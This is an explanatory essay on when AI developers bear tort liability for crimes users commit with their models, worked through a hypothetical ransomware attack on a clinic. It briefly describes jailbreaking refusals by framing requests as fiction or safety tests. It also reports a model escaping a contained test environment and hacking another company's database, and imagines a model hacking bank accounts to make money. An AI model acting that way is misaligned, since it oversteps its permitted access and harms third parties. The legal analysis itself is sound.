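# When an AI developer is responsible for harm that a user chose to commit

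## What it takes to hold a developer responsible for a user's crime

When someone uses an AI model to commit a crime, the victims may try to recover their losses from the developer, the company that trained the model and released it or sold access to it. Whether they can depends mainly on tort law, the rules under which people sue those who wrongfully harmed them. User misuse means deliberately using a model to harm someone. The models discussed here are general-purpose, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and most of what people do with them, such as drafting letters, fixing code or asking about a rash, has nothing to do with crime.

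When a user chooses to cause harm and a developer supplied a means, a court can hold the user, the developer, both or neither responsible. Few people doubt that the user should be held responsible. But the user may be anonymous, in another country or out of money, and a judgment against such a person won't pay the victims' medical bills, so victims seek compensation from the developer. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harm to consumers, including 30 new ones over a school massacre at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

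Courts have settled very little about when an AI developer is responsible for a user's crime. American tort law is largely state law, and judges rather than legislators made most of its basic rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Different states can therefore reach different answers on the same facts. Much of the reasoning also applies in the United Kingdom, which shares the common-law tradition.

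### The clinic case

In a hypothetical case, a man who cannot program decides to extort money from a medical clinic. With help from a general-purpose model, he disables the clinic's computers with ransomware, software that locks files until the owner pays. As a result, a patient's treatment goes wrong and she suffers a lasting injury. The developer had a misuse filter that screens conversations for signs of crime. It should have cut this conversation off but failed to detect it. The logs of the conversation still exist.

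*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. The clinic's patient is lucky to have the logs, because they let her show which model the man used and what it told him. Her dispute with the developer is about whether those facts make it responsible for the harm.

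Models also cause harm without being misused. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as when a chatbot invents a drug dose and a trusting user takes it. Sometimes a model does damage that no user asked for. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts to do it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a real example that came to light in July 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's online database.

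The distinction between malfunction and misuse affects what a victim has to prove. When a model plainly misbehaves, the misbehaviour is itself evidence that someone was careless, and Ramakrishnan would let a jury find against the developer on that evidence alone. A misused model may provide no such evidence, because it may have done what its user wanted and done it well. The distinction is less clear when the developer had trained the model to refuse. A model that helps with ransomware despite that training has arguably malfunctioned too, as the clinic's patient would argue.

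### What a developer controls

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Engineers start with roughly random weights and let a learning algorithm adjust them, over an enormous quantity of text, until the model predicts well what comes next. Further training gives the model particular skills and discourages particular behaviour. The developer chooses the data and the training methods, but it cannot learn everything the model is able to do by inspecting its weights. Ramakrishnan notes that the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities, including harmful ones, may become evident only after release.

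In this later training, the developer rewards the model for refusing certain requests, such as those for advice on making weapons. Users can get round these refusals by "jailbreaking", for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction or as an authorised safety test. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in 2025 that the strongest safeguards took longer and more sophisticated attacks to defeat, but it found a weakness in every system it tested. A court that required safeguards never to fail would be setting a standard that no developer meets.

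A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers has a second layer of control, over accounts. It can watch for suspicious patterns of use, ask users to verify their identity before it gives them access to certain abilities, and suspend people. It can also release a model in stages. Anthropic first gave one powerful recent model to selected parties, including those responsible for critical infrastructure, and later offered it more widely.

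All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a person with modest technical skill can then train away its refusals. The developer can't monitor that copy or take it back. Open release has benefits, since outside researchers can inspect the model and control of the technology is less concentrated, and Ramakrishnan treats its overall merits as still under debate. But open release changes what a victim can complain about. If the man in the clinic case had run a downloaded model on his own machine, the developer would have had no filter in place to fail and probably no logs to hand over. The patient would have to argue that releasing the weights was itself careless.

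### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. To win, the plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means showing that it is more likely true than not.

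A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. People generally owe it to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, so the patient's claim doesn't fail just because she never signed up for the model. However, judges limit the duty for policy reasons when ordinary commerce would otherwise end up in front of juries. American courts have ruled, for instance, that a car dealer has no duty to check that a customer has a valid driving licence. If a judge decides that a developer owes strangers no duty to guard against criminal users, the patient's claim fails without the court examining the filter.

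Breach is the failure to take that care. The risk has to be unreasonable. Plenty of risky conduct is not negligent, as the AI policy group Fathom stresses in an essay on developers' duties. Courts consider how foreseeable the harm was, how serious it might be and how burdensome a precaution would have been. So the fact that the clinic developer's filter missed a conversation is weak evidence of breach on its own. The patient would want to know how often the filter missed similar conversations in testing, whether staff knew of the gap, and what a better filter would have cost. Courts also generally treat a failure to follow safety standards that other companies observe as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

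Damage means a kind of injury the law recognises, such as bodily harm or damage to property. Judges have been less willing to award compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue. The injured patient therefore has a stronger claim than a business that only lost sales while the clinic was closed.

The remaining element is causation, which has two parts. According to UBC Wiki, some scholars prefer to list five elements instead of four because the word "cause" combines two distinct ideas.

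The factual part of causation requires a but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. The plaintiff must show that the defendant's breach, not just its product, was such a cause of her injury. This requirement is called breach causation. Suppose the patient proves that the man could never have attacked the clinic without the model. She still has to show that a reasonably good filter would have stopped him. If he would have talked his way past that filter too, the developer's carelessness was not a but-for cause of her injury. He might also have found equivalent help elsewhere. The model's marginal uplift is how much it added to what he already had.

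Proximate cause, the legal part of causation, limits which harms caused by a careless act the actor is responsible for. A defendant is typically responsible for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated, but not for remote or freakish ones. In misuse cases, the developer will argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause, a later event that ends the first actor's responsibility.

### Product liability and strict liability

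Strict liability is liability without proof that the defendant was careless. Its best-known form is product liability, under which a commercial seller pays for injuries caused by a defect that was in its product at the time of sale. Third parties can sue as well as buyers (Congressional Research Service, *Products Liability*, 2014), so never having used the model would not bar the patient from suing.

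Strict products liability is less strict in practice than its name suggests. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who favours applying it to AI, distinguishes three kinds of defect in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes a soft-drink bottle explode. A design defect lies in the blueprint itself. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about risks that are not obvious. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, but for design defects most American courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, and some require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. For warning defects, most courts ask what was reasonable.

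The clinic patient's most natural complaint is about design, that the developer should have built a better filter or trained firmer refusals. She would end up arguing about the cost and effectiveness of safeguards, much as she would in negligence, but the focus would be the model rather than the company's conduct.

A plaintiff suing under product liability would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product. Traditionally, products are physical things, and services such as a doctor's or an architect's fall under negligence. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Sharkey would drop the requirement that a product be tangible and count AI as a product because of the scale on which it can do harm. Even if courts agree, product liability follows commercial sale and distribution, so it would not cover many open-weight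 releases or a thief's use of stolen weights.

A broader form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and put others at great risk even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. Judges have been slow to add activities to this category, and they typically don't apply the rule to a dangerous object once it has left the defendant's hands.

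Strict liability looks hardest to defend in cases of misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. Under a fully general strict rule, the developer pays even though it only released a model that teaches well. A company might respond by withholding useful abilities from everyone, and it would struggle to get insurance because nobody can list in advance all the ways people might abuse a general-purpose tool. This is a strong objection to liability for misuse as such, but it has less force in the clinic developer's case if the patient can show that a better filter was affordable and would have worked.

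### Damages, guilt and penalties

A successful plaintiff in a tort case receives money, but the defendant is not convicted of a crime. Compensatory damages are meant to cover the plaintiff's losses, including pain and suffering. In exceptional cases, a court adds punitive damages for egregious behaviour.

To convict someone of a crime, the state must prosecute them and prove their guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious offences, it must also prove a guilty state of mind. The man who attacked the clinic would face charges, but a developer that did not know of him probably would not. This is one reason the argument over developers' responsibility takes place mostly in civil courts.

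A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule even if nobody was harmed, and the money goes to the government, not to a victim. The fine can still help a victim who sues, because courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence when the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. But a company that obeyed every regulation may still have been negligent, unless a legislature has provided otherwise.

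### The stages of a lawsuit

A federal civil case starts when the plaintiff files a complaint, which describes the harm and the defendant's alleged part in it, and serves a copy on the defendant, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. The defendant often replies with a motion to dismiss. The ground that matters most here is failure to state a claim, where the defendant argues in effect that the law gives the plaintiff no remedy "even if everything in this complaint is true" (Laizure, *When can you file a Rule 12(b)(6) motion to dismiss?*). The judge hears no witnesses, accepts the well-pleaded facts as true, and decides whether they make the claim "plausible on its face". In *Sqwin SA v. Walmart Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas restated this standard as more than a sheer possibility but less than a probability.

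If the claim survives, discovery follows, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. At this stage the clinic's patient would seek the developer's test results for its filter. After discovery, a judge may grant summary judgment, a decision without trial, if the important facts are no longer in dispute. Few of the remaining cases go to trial, because the parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims first.

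Most rulings about AI developers so far come from the earliest of these stages, and it is easy to read too much into them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the chatbots, died by suicide. The decision allowed the litigation to proceed, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) put it at the time, but did not establish fault. News came in January 2026 that the companies had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether they were careless.

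OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. A judge who accepts such an argument sets a rule about duty or foreseeability that later defendants can cite, while one who rejects it decides only that the plaintiff may go on to look for evidence.

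## Would the harm have happened without the model

Suppose the judge lets the clinic patient's suit go ahead, and discovery turns up the logs, poor test results for the misuse filter, and an email from an engineer who wanted to fix it. The developer's lawyers can accept all of this and still argue that the man would have attacked the clinic without the model. If they are right, the patient will usually lose, however careless the developer was.

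### Three versions of the clinic case

To decide whether something was a but-for cause, a court asks whether the injury would still have happened without it, if everything else had stayed the same. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the answer is a judgment of probability. Strictly, the court should imagine removing only the developer's carelessness, not the whole model, but it is easier to start by removing the model's help and return to the carelessness afterwards.

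Suppose that without the model, the man would have spent a few evenings on forums, found the same help, copied some ransomware and locked the clinic's files anyway. Then the model's help was not a but-for cause of the harm. But a lot depends on whether the help really was the same, because this man can't program, and searching the web wouldn't have given him a diagnosis of his own error messages or shown him which line to fix.

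A delay can also change who is harmed. If searching would have taken him three more weeks, he would have attacked the clinic while someone else was being treated, and this patient would have gone home unharmed. The model's help was then a but-for cause of her harm. A judge might still call the timing a coincidence and reject the claim for lack of proximate cause. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to hold a tram driver's speeding against him when a tree fell on his tram, although at a lawful speed he would have been somewhere else.

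Suppose another company's model would have given the man the same help. A court that applies the but-for test mechanically would again rule for the developer. This result is uncomfortable if the rival would have helped only because its own filter was just as bad. If the man had gone to the rival first, the rival could have made the same argument about the developer, so the patient would lose whichever company she sued. If the rival's filter was good enough to stop him, the developer's help is a but-for cause again, so the developer's liability can depend on how careful its competitors are.

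In the last version, the man spent a month on forums, got nowhere and gave up. Then he pasted his broken code into the model, which fixed it. This version satisfies the test. Ramakrishnan describes a similar case, in which a model may have enabled a cyberattack that its user would not otherwise have carried out. The developer's best reply is that the man would have tried again later. The patient would answer with the man's search history and what he told the model about being stuck.

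Researchers who measure uplift across groups also have to choose a baseline, but the court compares what one man did with what he would have done without the model.

### Where the but-for test goes wrong

Two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have been enough, so neither person's carelessness was a but-for cause. Courts have long refused to deny the owner compensation on that ground. In 1920 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a railway in a case of merging fires, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*. An AI equivalent would be a man who gets a working ransomware program from each of two models and launches both at the clinic in the same minute.

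The test also fails when one cause pre-empts another by doing the damage first. Someone poisons a traveller's tea, but a second person shoots the traveller dead before the poison acts. The traveller would have died without the shot, yet it was plainly the gunman who killed him, not the poisoner.

California uses a substantial-factor test. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian cites the California Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* for this test and expects the negligence claims over chatbot-linked deaths to depend on causation. The state's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. This test handles the merging fires well, since each fire contributed a great deal.

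The substantial-factor test helps the clinic's patient less than it seems to. The same instructions include an optional sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges leave the sentence out when there are duplicate causes, but in an ordinary case it restores the but-for test. The phrase "substantial factor" also gives jurors little guidance on how much is substantial. The American Law Institute publishes Restatements that summarise American common law for judges, and it dropped the phrase from its current treatment of physical harm.

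Law professor Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under Wright's test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, which gives the test its usual name, NESS. To apply it:

1. List the conditions that actually existed before the injury.
2. Find a set of them that was together enough to produce the injury.
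3. Take the defendant's contribution out of that set. If what remains is no longer enough, the contribution was a cause, even if some other set would also have been enough.

Each of the merging fires passes the test because it belongs to a set of conditions (that fire, dry timber, wind) that would not have been enough to burn the house without it. The shot also passes. The poison fails because any set in which poison kills the traveller must include his being alive when it takes effect, and he was already dead by then.

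Wright's test changes the answer in two of the three versions of the clinic case. The man's plan, the clinic's weak security and the model's instructions were together enough for the attack, and the first two would not have been enough without the instructions. The test counts only what actually happened, so it excludes the web pages he never opened and the rival model he never used. The model's help was therefore a cause in all three versions. A court could accept that the model contributed and still find, when deciding what the developer owes the patient, that she is no worse off than she would have been without its help.

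Wright's test is broad enough that the laptop maker and the electricity company also pass it, so courts need the other elements of negligence to limit who is liable. Critics have objected that nobody can say which sets are "sufficient" without already having some idea of what causes what. Few judges apply the test by name, but for duplicate causes like the fires, the Restatement reaches the same result by treating each as a cause.

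### Material contribution in English law

English courts also start from the but-for test, but they allow an exception called material contribution, developed mostly in industrial disease cases. In *Holmes v Poeton* (2023), a man had developed Parkinson's disease after years of exposure to a toxic solvent at work. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a note on the case from Cambridge's law faculty, quotes a simplified model used by one of the judges. In the model, a person has 100 units of a type of nerve cell and falls ill once 70 are destroyed. A court could easily find that the solvent materially contributed to the disease if it destroyed 35 units, but the answer is less obvious if it destroyed one.

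According to the law reporters ICLR, the Court of Appeal held that someone who materially contributes to an indivisible injury, one that can't be split into parts, is liable for all of it. The claimant, Holmes, still lost because the evidence did not show that the solvent had contributed to his illness. The judges left open what should happen when an injury has more causes than were needed to produce it.

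The material contribution exception to the but-for test is narrow. In 2025 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim that a psychiatrist's negligence had materially contributed to a patient's suicide, and LexisNexis reports that the court reaffirmed but-for as the primary test. Lawyers distinguish material contribution from the *Fairchild* rule, under which showing that the defendant increased the risk of an injury can be enough to establish causation.

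The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group, saw no reason in principle why material contribution could not apply to AI, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports. The taskforce's 2026 statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, is not binding and concerns "non-deliberate AI harms". Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) takes that to mean the liability of people who did not set out to cause harm, which would include the developer in the clinic case but not the man.

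Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, describe the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one using an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. If neither plant's waste was enough by itself, each plant passes the ordinary but-for test, because the river would have stayed below the threshold without its waste. The exception becomes useful when there is a third plant and any two would have been enough. Then no single plant's waste was necessary or sufficient, which is the situation Mishcon de Reya describes.

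The AI equivalent is a man who assembles an attack from three carelessly guarded models when any two would have been enough. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that the material contribution rule requires several wrongdoers whose combined conduct was a but-for cause of the damage. The clinic case is different because the man never opened the rival model or read the web page, so neither contributed to the harm. The patient therefore can't use material contribution to overcome the objection that he could have used one of them instead.

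### Breach causation, step by step

So far the question has been what would have happened without the model's help. The patient must also prove breach causation, which ties her injury to the developer's carelessness. Ramakrishnan notes that scholars also call this requirement "tortious-aspect causation" and cites the same 1985 article by Wright. Wright's test therefore doesn't excuse her from it. She has to go through roughly these steps:

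1. Show that the man used this developer's model.
2. Identify the precaution the developer should have taken. Here it is a filter as good as reasonable care required, which is not the same as a perfect one.
3. Show that this filter would have caught his conversation, and early enough to matter.
4. Show what he would have done next. He might have quit, reworded the request, opened a new account or gone to a rival.
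5. Show that, as a result, she would not have been injured.

A claim can fail even if each step in it is more likely than not. Suppose the developer's filter stopped 50 of 100 conversations like his, and a reasonable filter would have stopped those 50 and 30 more. His conversation was one of the 50 that got through, so the chance that a reasonable filter would have stopped it is 30 in 50, or 60 per cent. Suppose also that 70 per cent of men in his position would have abandoned the attack once blocked. The chance that a reasonable filter would have saved the patient is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, which is less than even. Jurors don't usually multiply like this, but a good defence lawyer will take them through the steps one at a time.

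The first step is easy for the clinic's patient because she has the logs. It is much harder with an open-weight model, because victims will struggle to prove which model an attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that the causation requirement therefore gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence law slightly offsets this incentive, because a jury may find the release itself careless.

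### Does the opacity of models make this impossible?

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, thinks many deserving plaintiffs will lose because they cannot prove breach causation. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he predicted that courts would look for an off-the-shelf practice that a reasonable company would have adopted and that would have prevented the injury, and would be unlikely to ask whether the company should have released such a model at all. If nobody yet knows how to prevent a certain kind of failure, the plaintiff cannot name a precaution the company should have taken.

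The opacity of AI models adds a second difficulty. In Ramakrishnan's account of Weil's argument, a plaintiff injured after a model gave someone dangerous advice might prove that the developer carelessly skipped a round of safety testing. She would still have to show that the testing would have led the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard, and that this would have prevented her injury. Nobody can trace a path through the model's inner workings from the missing test to the harmful answer. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), Weil writes that it "may not be possible" to prove that a specific precaution would have prevented an injury.

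Ramakrishnan thinks the worry about opacity has some force here, but doubts that courts need to look inside the model. Courts decide whether people were careless without understanding the neuroscience of the human brain. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise argue that conventional tort principles can resolve many of the problems that AI seems to pose. *Foreseeing the unforeseeable* goes further and treats opacity as partly the developers' doing, because they often prioritize accuracy and efficiency over interpretability. That argument concerns what developers could foresee, but it also makes it harder for them to benefit from uncertainty they helped create.

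How much the model's opacity matters depends on which precaution the developer failed to take. A misuse filter can sit outside the model, so an expert can run the man's saved messages through a better filter and see whether it stops them. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the UK taskforce envisages experiments of roughly this kind, with experts reviewing prompts and generating different scenarios. If the complaint is that the developer should have trained firmer refusals, the expert needs a differently trained model, and one run won't settle much because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the developer skipped testing, much of the uncertainty is about whether the managers would have acted on a bad result. Their emails and past decisions may be better evidence of that than the model's weights.

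So Weil's argument is weaker in the clinic case than in a case where a model does damage that nobody asked for. The patient's harder problem is step four, proving what the criminal would have done next if blocked, which would be hard even if engineers understood the model completely. Courts can ease a plaintiff's burden of proof, but that doesn't change what she is trying to prove.

### "Someone else would have supplied it"

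Step four is where the developer brings in substitute suppliers. As a claim about causation, its argument runs:

1. If this developer had refused, the man would have got equivalent help elsewhere.
2. With that help, he would have injured the same patient in the same way.
3. Conduct causes an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it.
4. So the developer did not cause the injury.

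The first premise is a factual claim, and people tend to accept it too quickly. The existence of a rival's model doesn't show that it would have helped, or that this man could have used what it gave him. The premise also becomes less true as more companies adopt decent safeguards, so a developer that relies on it relies partly on other companies' carelessness. Good evidence would be specific to the user, such as a second account he already had open. OpenAI has made this sort of claim about a shooter who, it says, turned to other tools.

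A developer can establish the first premise, that equivalent help was available, and still fail on the second. Going elsewhere takes time and gives the man another chance to lose interest, make a mistake or attract attention. A second company might suspend his account. If any of this would probably have stopped him, or made him miss this patient, the argument fails.

The gunman and the merging fires show that the third premise is false as a general account of causation. The clinic case differs from both because the rival model had done nothing, whereas the poison was already in the traveller's body. That difference weakens the developer's position under Wright's test, because an unused substitute is not a cause. But negligence cases start from the ordinary but-for test, under which the difference doesn't matter. A developer that proves the first two premises therefore has a good chance of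 winning in court, even though its model helped the man.

Some litigants want judges to change this. Garden Court Chambers' *Material contribution* describes a New Zealand climate case, *Smith v Fonterra*, in which the claimant argued that people who contribute to a harm should bear causal responsibility even if it would have happened without their share. This rule would still require a contribution, such as the one emitters make to warming, so it would not apply to a supplier that contributed nothing. It would apply to the clinic developer if a court treated the model's help as a contribution.

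Outside negligence, judges sometimes reject the argument that the same thing would have happened anyway. The UK Supreme Court held in 2025 that a fiduciary, someone bound to act in another's interests, can't keep profits made from that position by arguing that they would have made the same profits without any breach, according to XXIV Old Buildings' *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025). But that rule takes away a gain, and the clinic's patient wants compensation for a loss. To assess her loss, a court has to compare her position with the one she would otherwise have been in.

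People also use the argument to reject blame:

1. If this developer had refused, the man would have got equivalent help elsewhere.
2. So refusing would have spared nobody.
3. Supplying help is wrong only if refusing would have spared somebody.
4. So the developer did nothing wrong.

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more enthusiastically. Anyone who counts only consequences seems bound to tell George to accept. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do.

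Other philosophers take replaceability more seriously. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill used it to defend taking lucrative but morally controversial jobs in order to donate the earnings. He argued that the harm a job does is a weaker reason to turn it down if someone else would have done the same work. The defense also depends on the donations doing some good. A developer could point to its model's many harmless uses as a comparable good, but a better filter might have blocked the harmful use while preserving nearly all of them.

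In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit attacked the third premise. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, since the other's bullet would have killed him anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. This fits a case where two companies both help the user. It fits less well when one company helped and the other only would have, since the second has not yet done anything.

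Work on complicity, or sharing in another person's wrong, starts from what the helper did. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a harm they intentionally take part in, even if their own part made no difference. In one of his examples, the bombing of Dresden, the raid would have been much the same without any one crew. But those crews meant to take part, and the clinic developer didn't intend to take part in an extortion, so Kutz's principle doesn't obviously apply to the developer.

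In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that someone who knowingly contributes to another person's wrong can be to blame even without sharing that person's purpose. How much blame they bear depends on factors such as how central the contribution was. On this view, a company that knew its filter regularly missed ransomware requests is more to blame than one that had no reason to suspect it, whatever the man could have found elsewhere.

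The second premise is also weak because the developer chose one filter for all users, before it knew anything about this man. Suppose 1,000 people will ask the model for help with an attack, and that 900 of them have an equally good substitute and 100 have none. A filter that stopped the model from helping any of them would prevent 100 attacks. A developer that leaves the filter out can truthfully say that most of the attackers would have managed without its model, but it has still carelessly allowed 100 attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

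But a negligence suit is about one injury. If nobody can tell which attackers had substitutes, each victim can show only a one-in-ten chance that the filter would have saved her. Under the ordinary standard of proof, all of them lose, including the victims of the 100 attacks that the filter would have prevented.

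## When a criminal's own choice ends the supplier's responsibility

Even if a patient proves that a better filter would have saved her, the developer can argue that the man's own decision to extort money from a clinic was a superseding cause, which would leave him alone responsible. A century ago, most American judges would probably have agreed. Today they are more likely to ask why the developer's conduct was careless. But when a supplier has only sold something ordinary, they often still dismiss the case for a different reason.

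### From the last wrongdoer to the scope of the risk

In 1910 Kentucky's highest court heard a claim against a railway that had carelessly derailed a tank car and spilled gasoline into a street. A man struck a match, and the explosion injured someone nearby. As Kowert (2017) recounts in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, the court decided that the railway could be liable if the man was lighting a cigar, but not if he meant to start a fire, because then his act was a superseding cause.

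H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this rule its best-known defence in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They thought it matched how people ordinarily decide who caused a harm. In one of their examples, someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze spreads the flames and the forest burns down, the smoker caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. On this view, responsibility for the results of a free, deliberate and informed act doesn't extend to people who acted earlier.

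The old rule almost completely protected property owners from suits over crimes on their premises. *Managing Risk*, a guide for owners by the law firm Carlton Fields, explains that the owner was thought not to have caused the harm because the crime was someone else's act.

Some early exceptions involved defendants whose job included protecting the victim. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a Virginia case that the tort scholars Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) discuss in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, a conductor put a passenger off a train at an unsafe spot between stops, and strangers raped her as she walked to a station. The court held that the railway could be liable, since it had a duty to protect passengers from attacks it had reason to expect. The first Restatement, in the 1930s, already contained a general rule of this kind, which *Wallace v. Der-Ohanian* quotes. The second Restatement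 (1965) kept that rule as section 449, next to a section that states the starting point:

- Section 448: a deliberate wrong or crime is a superseding cause even if someone's carelessness created the opportunity for it. The exception is where the careless person realised, or should have realised, that the opportunity might arise and that somebody might take it.
- Section 449: if the likelihood of a particular act is one of the hazards that make someone's conduct careless, that act does not relieve them of liability, even if it is a crime.

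Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's illustration of the second idea. A zoo that lets a tiger escape can't avoid liability by blaming the tiger.

The third Restatement (2010) builds on the same idea, the scope-of-risk rule. Section 29 limits a person's liability to harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies that limit when a force of nature or someone else's independent act also helped cause the harm. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits another person's misconduct.

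The third Restatement drops the word "superseding", and Steenson (2023) notes that it also rejects the term "proximate cause". A textbook on H2O, a platform for open legal casebooks, concludes that the results are much the same as under the second Restatement. The reasoning, however, has changed. Goldberg and Zipursky imagine a carmaker whose defective car stalls on a railway line, where a train driver with plenty of time to stop rams it out of malice. Under section 34 the carmaker is not liable, because the risk of a driver doing this is not one of the reasons for building cars that don't stall. The carmaker would also not be liable if a sinkhole swallowed the car, so the driver's free choice, which would have decided the case in 1910, carries no special weight.

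### The free-choice argument

Many people still find the older rule intuitive. According to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, first-year law students typically begin by doubting that anyone should be liable in negligence for somebody else's deliberate crime. Their reasoning might run like this:

1. The wrongdoer acted voluntarily.
2. Earlier suppliers do not cause voluntary acts.
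3. People are responsible only for harm they cause.
4. So the wrongdoer alone is responsible.

The third premise usually goes unstated. We can test the argument with two cases. In the first, a landlord ignores a tenant's complaints about a broken lock until an intruder walks in and attacks her. In the second, a shop sells an ordinary kitchen knife to a man who stabs his neighbour.

The first premise is true in both cases. It would be false if the knife buyer were a small child, or if someone had threatened the intruder's family to make him go in. Both men chose freely, so this premise can't explain why a court might hold the landlord liable and not the shop.

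Whether the second premise is true depends on what "cause" means. The landlord didn't make the intruder do anything, but the broken lock was a but-for cause of the attack if the intruder was trying doors and would have given up at a locked one. The knife probably wasn't, because the man could have taken one from his own kitchen. Hart and Honoré used a stricter sense, in which only the stranger with the petrol caused the forest fire. The argument is tempting because its second premise is plausible in the strict sense and its third in the but-for sense, but it works only if "cause" has the same meaning in both.

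If "cause" has its strict sense throughout the argument, the landlord's case refutes the third premise. People lock front doors mainly to keep out those who would choose to come in and do wrong. If an intruder's choice always relieved the landlord of responsibility, the duty to mend the lock would protect tenants from almost nothing. Hart and Honoré accepted this, and treated giving others an opportunity to do harm as a separate ground of responsibility. English judges had already applied that ground in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), where a decorator who left a house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper had to pay for the jewellery a thief took.

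A shop that sells a kitchen knife to an apparently ordinary adult is not liable if he uses it in a crime, because the sale wasn't careless. If he had announced his plan at the till, his freedom to change his mind would be a poor defence for the shop.

The conclusion also assumes that responsibility is exclusive. Making the landlord pay the tenant doesn't make the intruder any less guilty.

A better version of the argument doesn't depend on causation. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest with a history of heavy drinking left a New Year's party drunk and hit another car, killing one person and seriously injuring three. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed the injured people no duty, because a guest "does not park his autonomy at the door". The plaintiff's side had praised a hostess who froze her guests' car keys in ice until she thought them fit to drive, but the court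 declined to require that of everyone. Treating adults as responsible means that others don't have to supervise them, and supervision burdens the sober guests too. A developer could likewise argue that screening conversations burdens people who only want help with a letter. This is a serious objection to a duty to watch users closely, but a weaker one for a developer that already screens conversations and does it badly.

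### How foreseeable the crime has to be

The modern rule depends heavily on foreseeability, and some crimes are much more foreseeable than others. Some customer will almost certainly commit a crime with any product that sells in large numbers. If one user in a million attempts a serious crime with a model, a developer with 500 million users should expect 500 attempts. Courts are reluctant to base liability on this alone, since the same is true of knives and telephones. In *Curtis Gene Hoyt v. Gutterz Bowl & Lounge L.L.C*, Justice Hecht (2013) warned against demanding excessive precautions where misconduct is foreseeable only "in the abstract".

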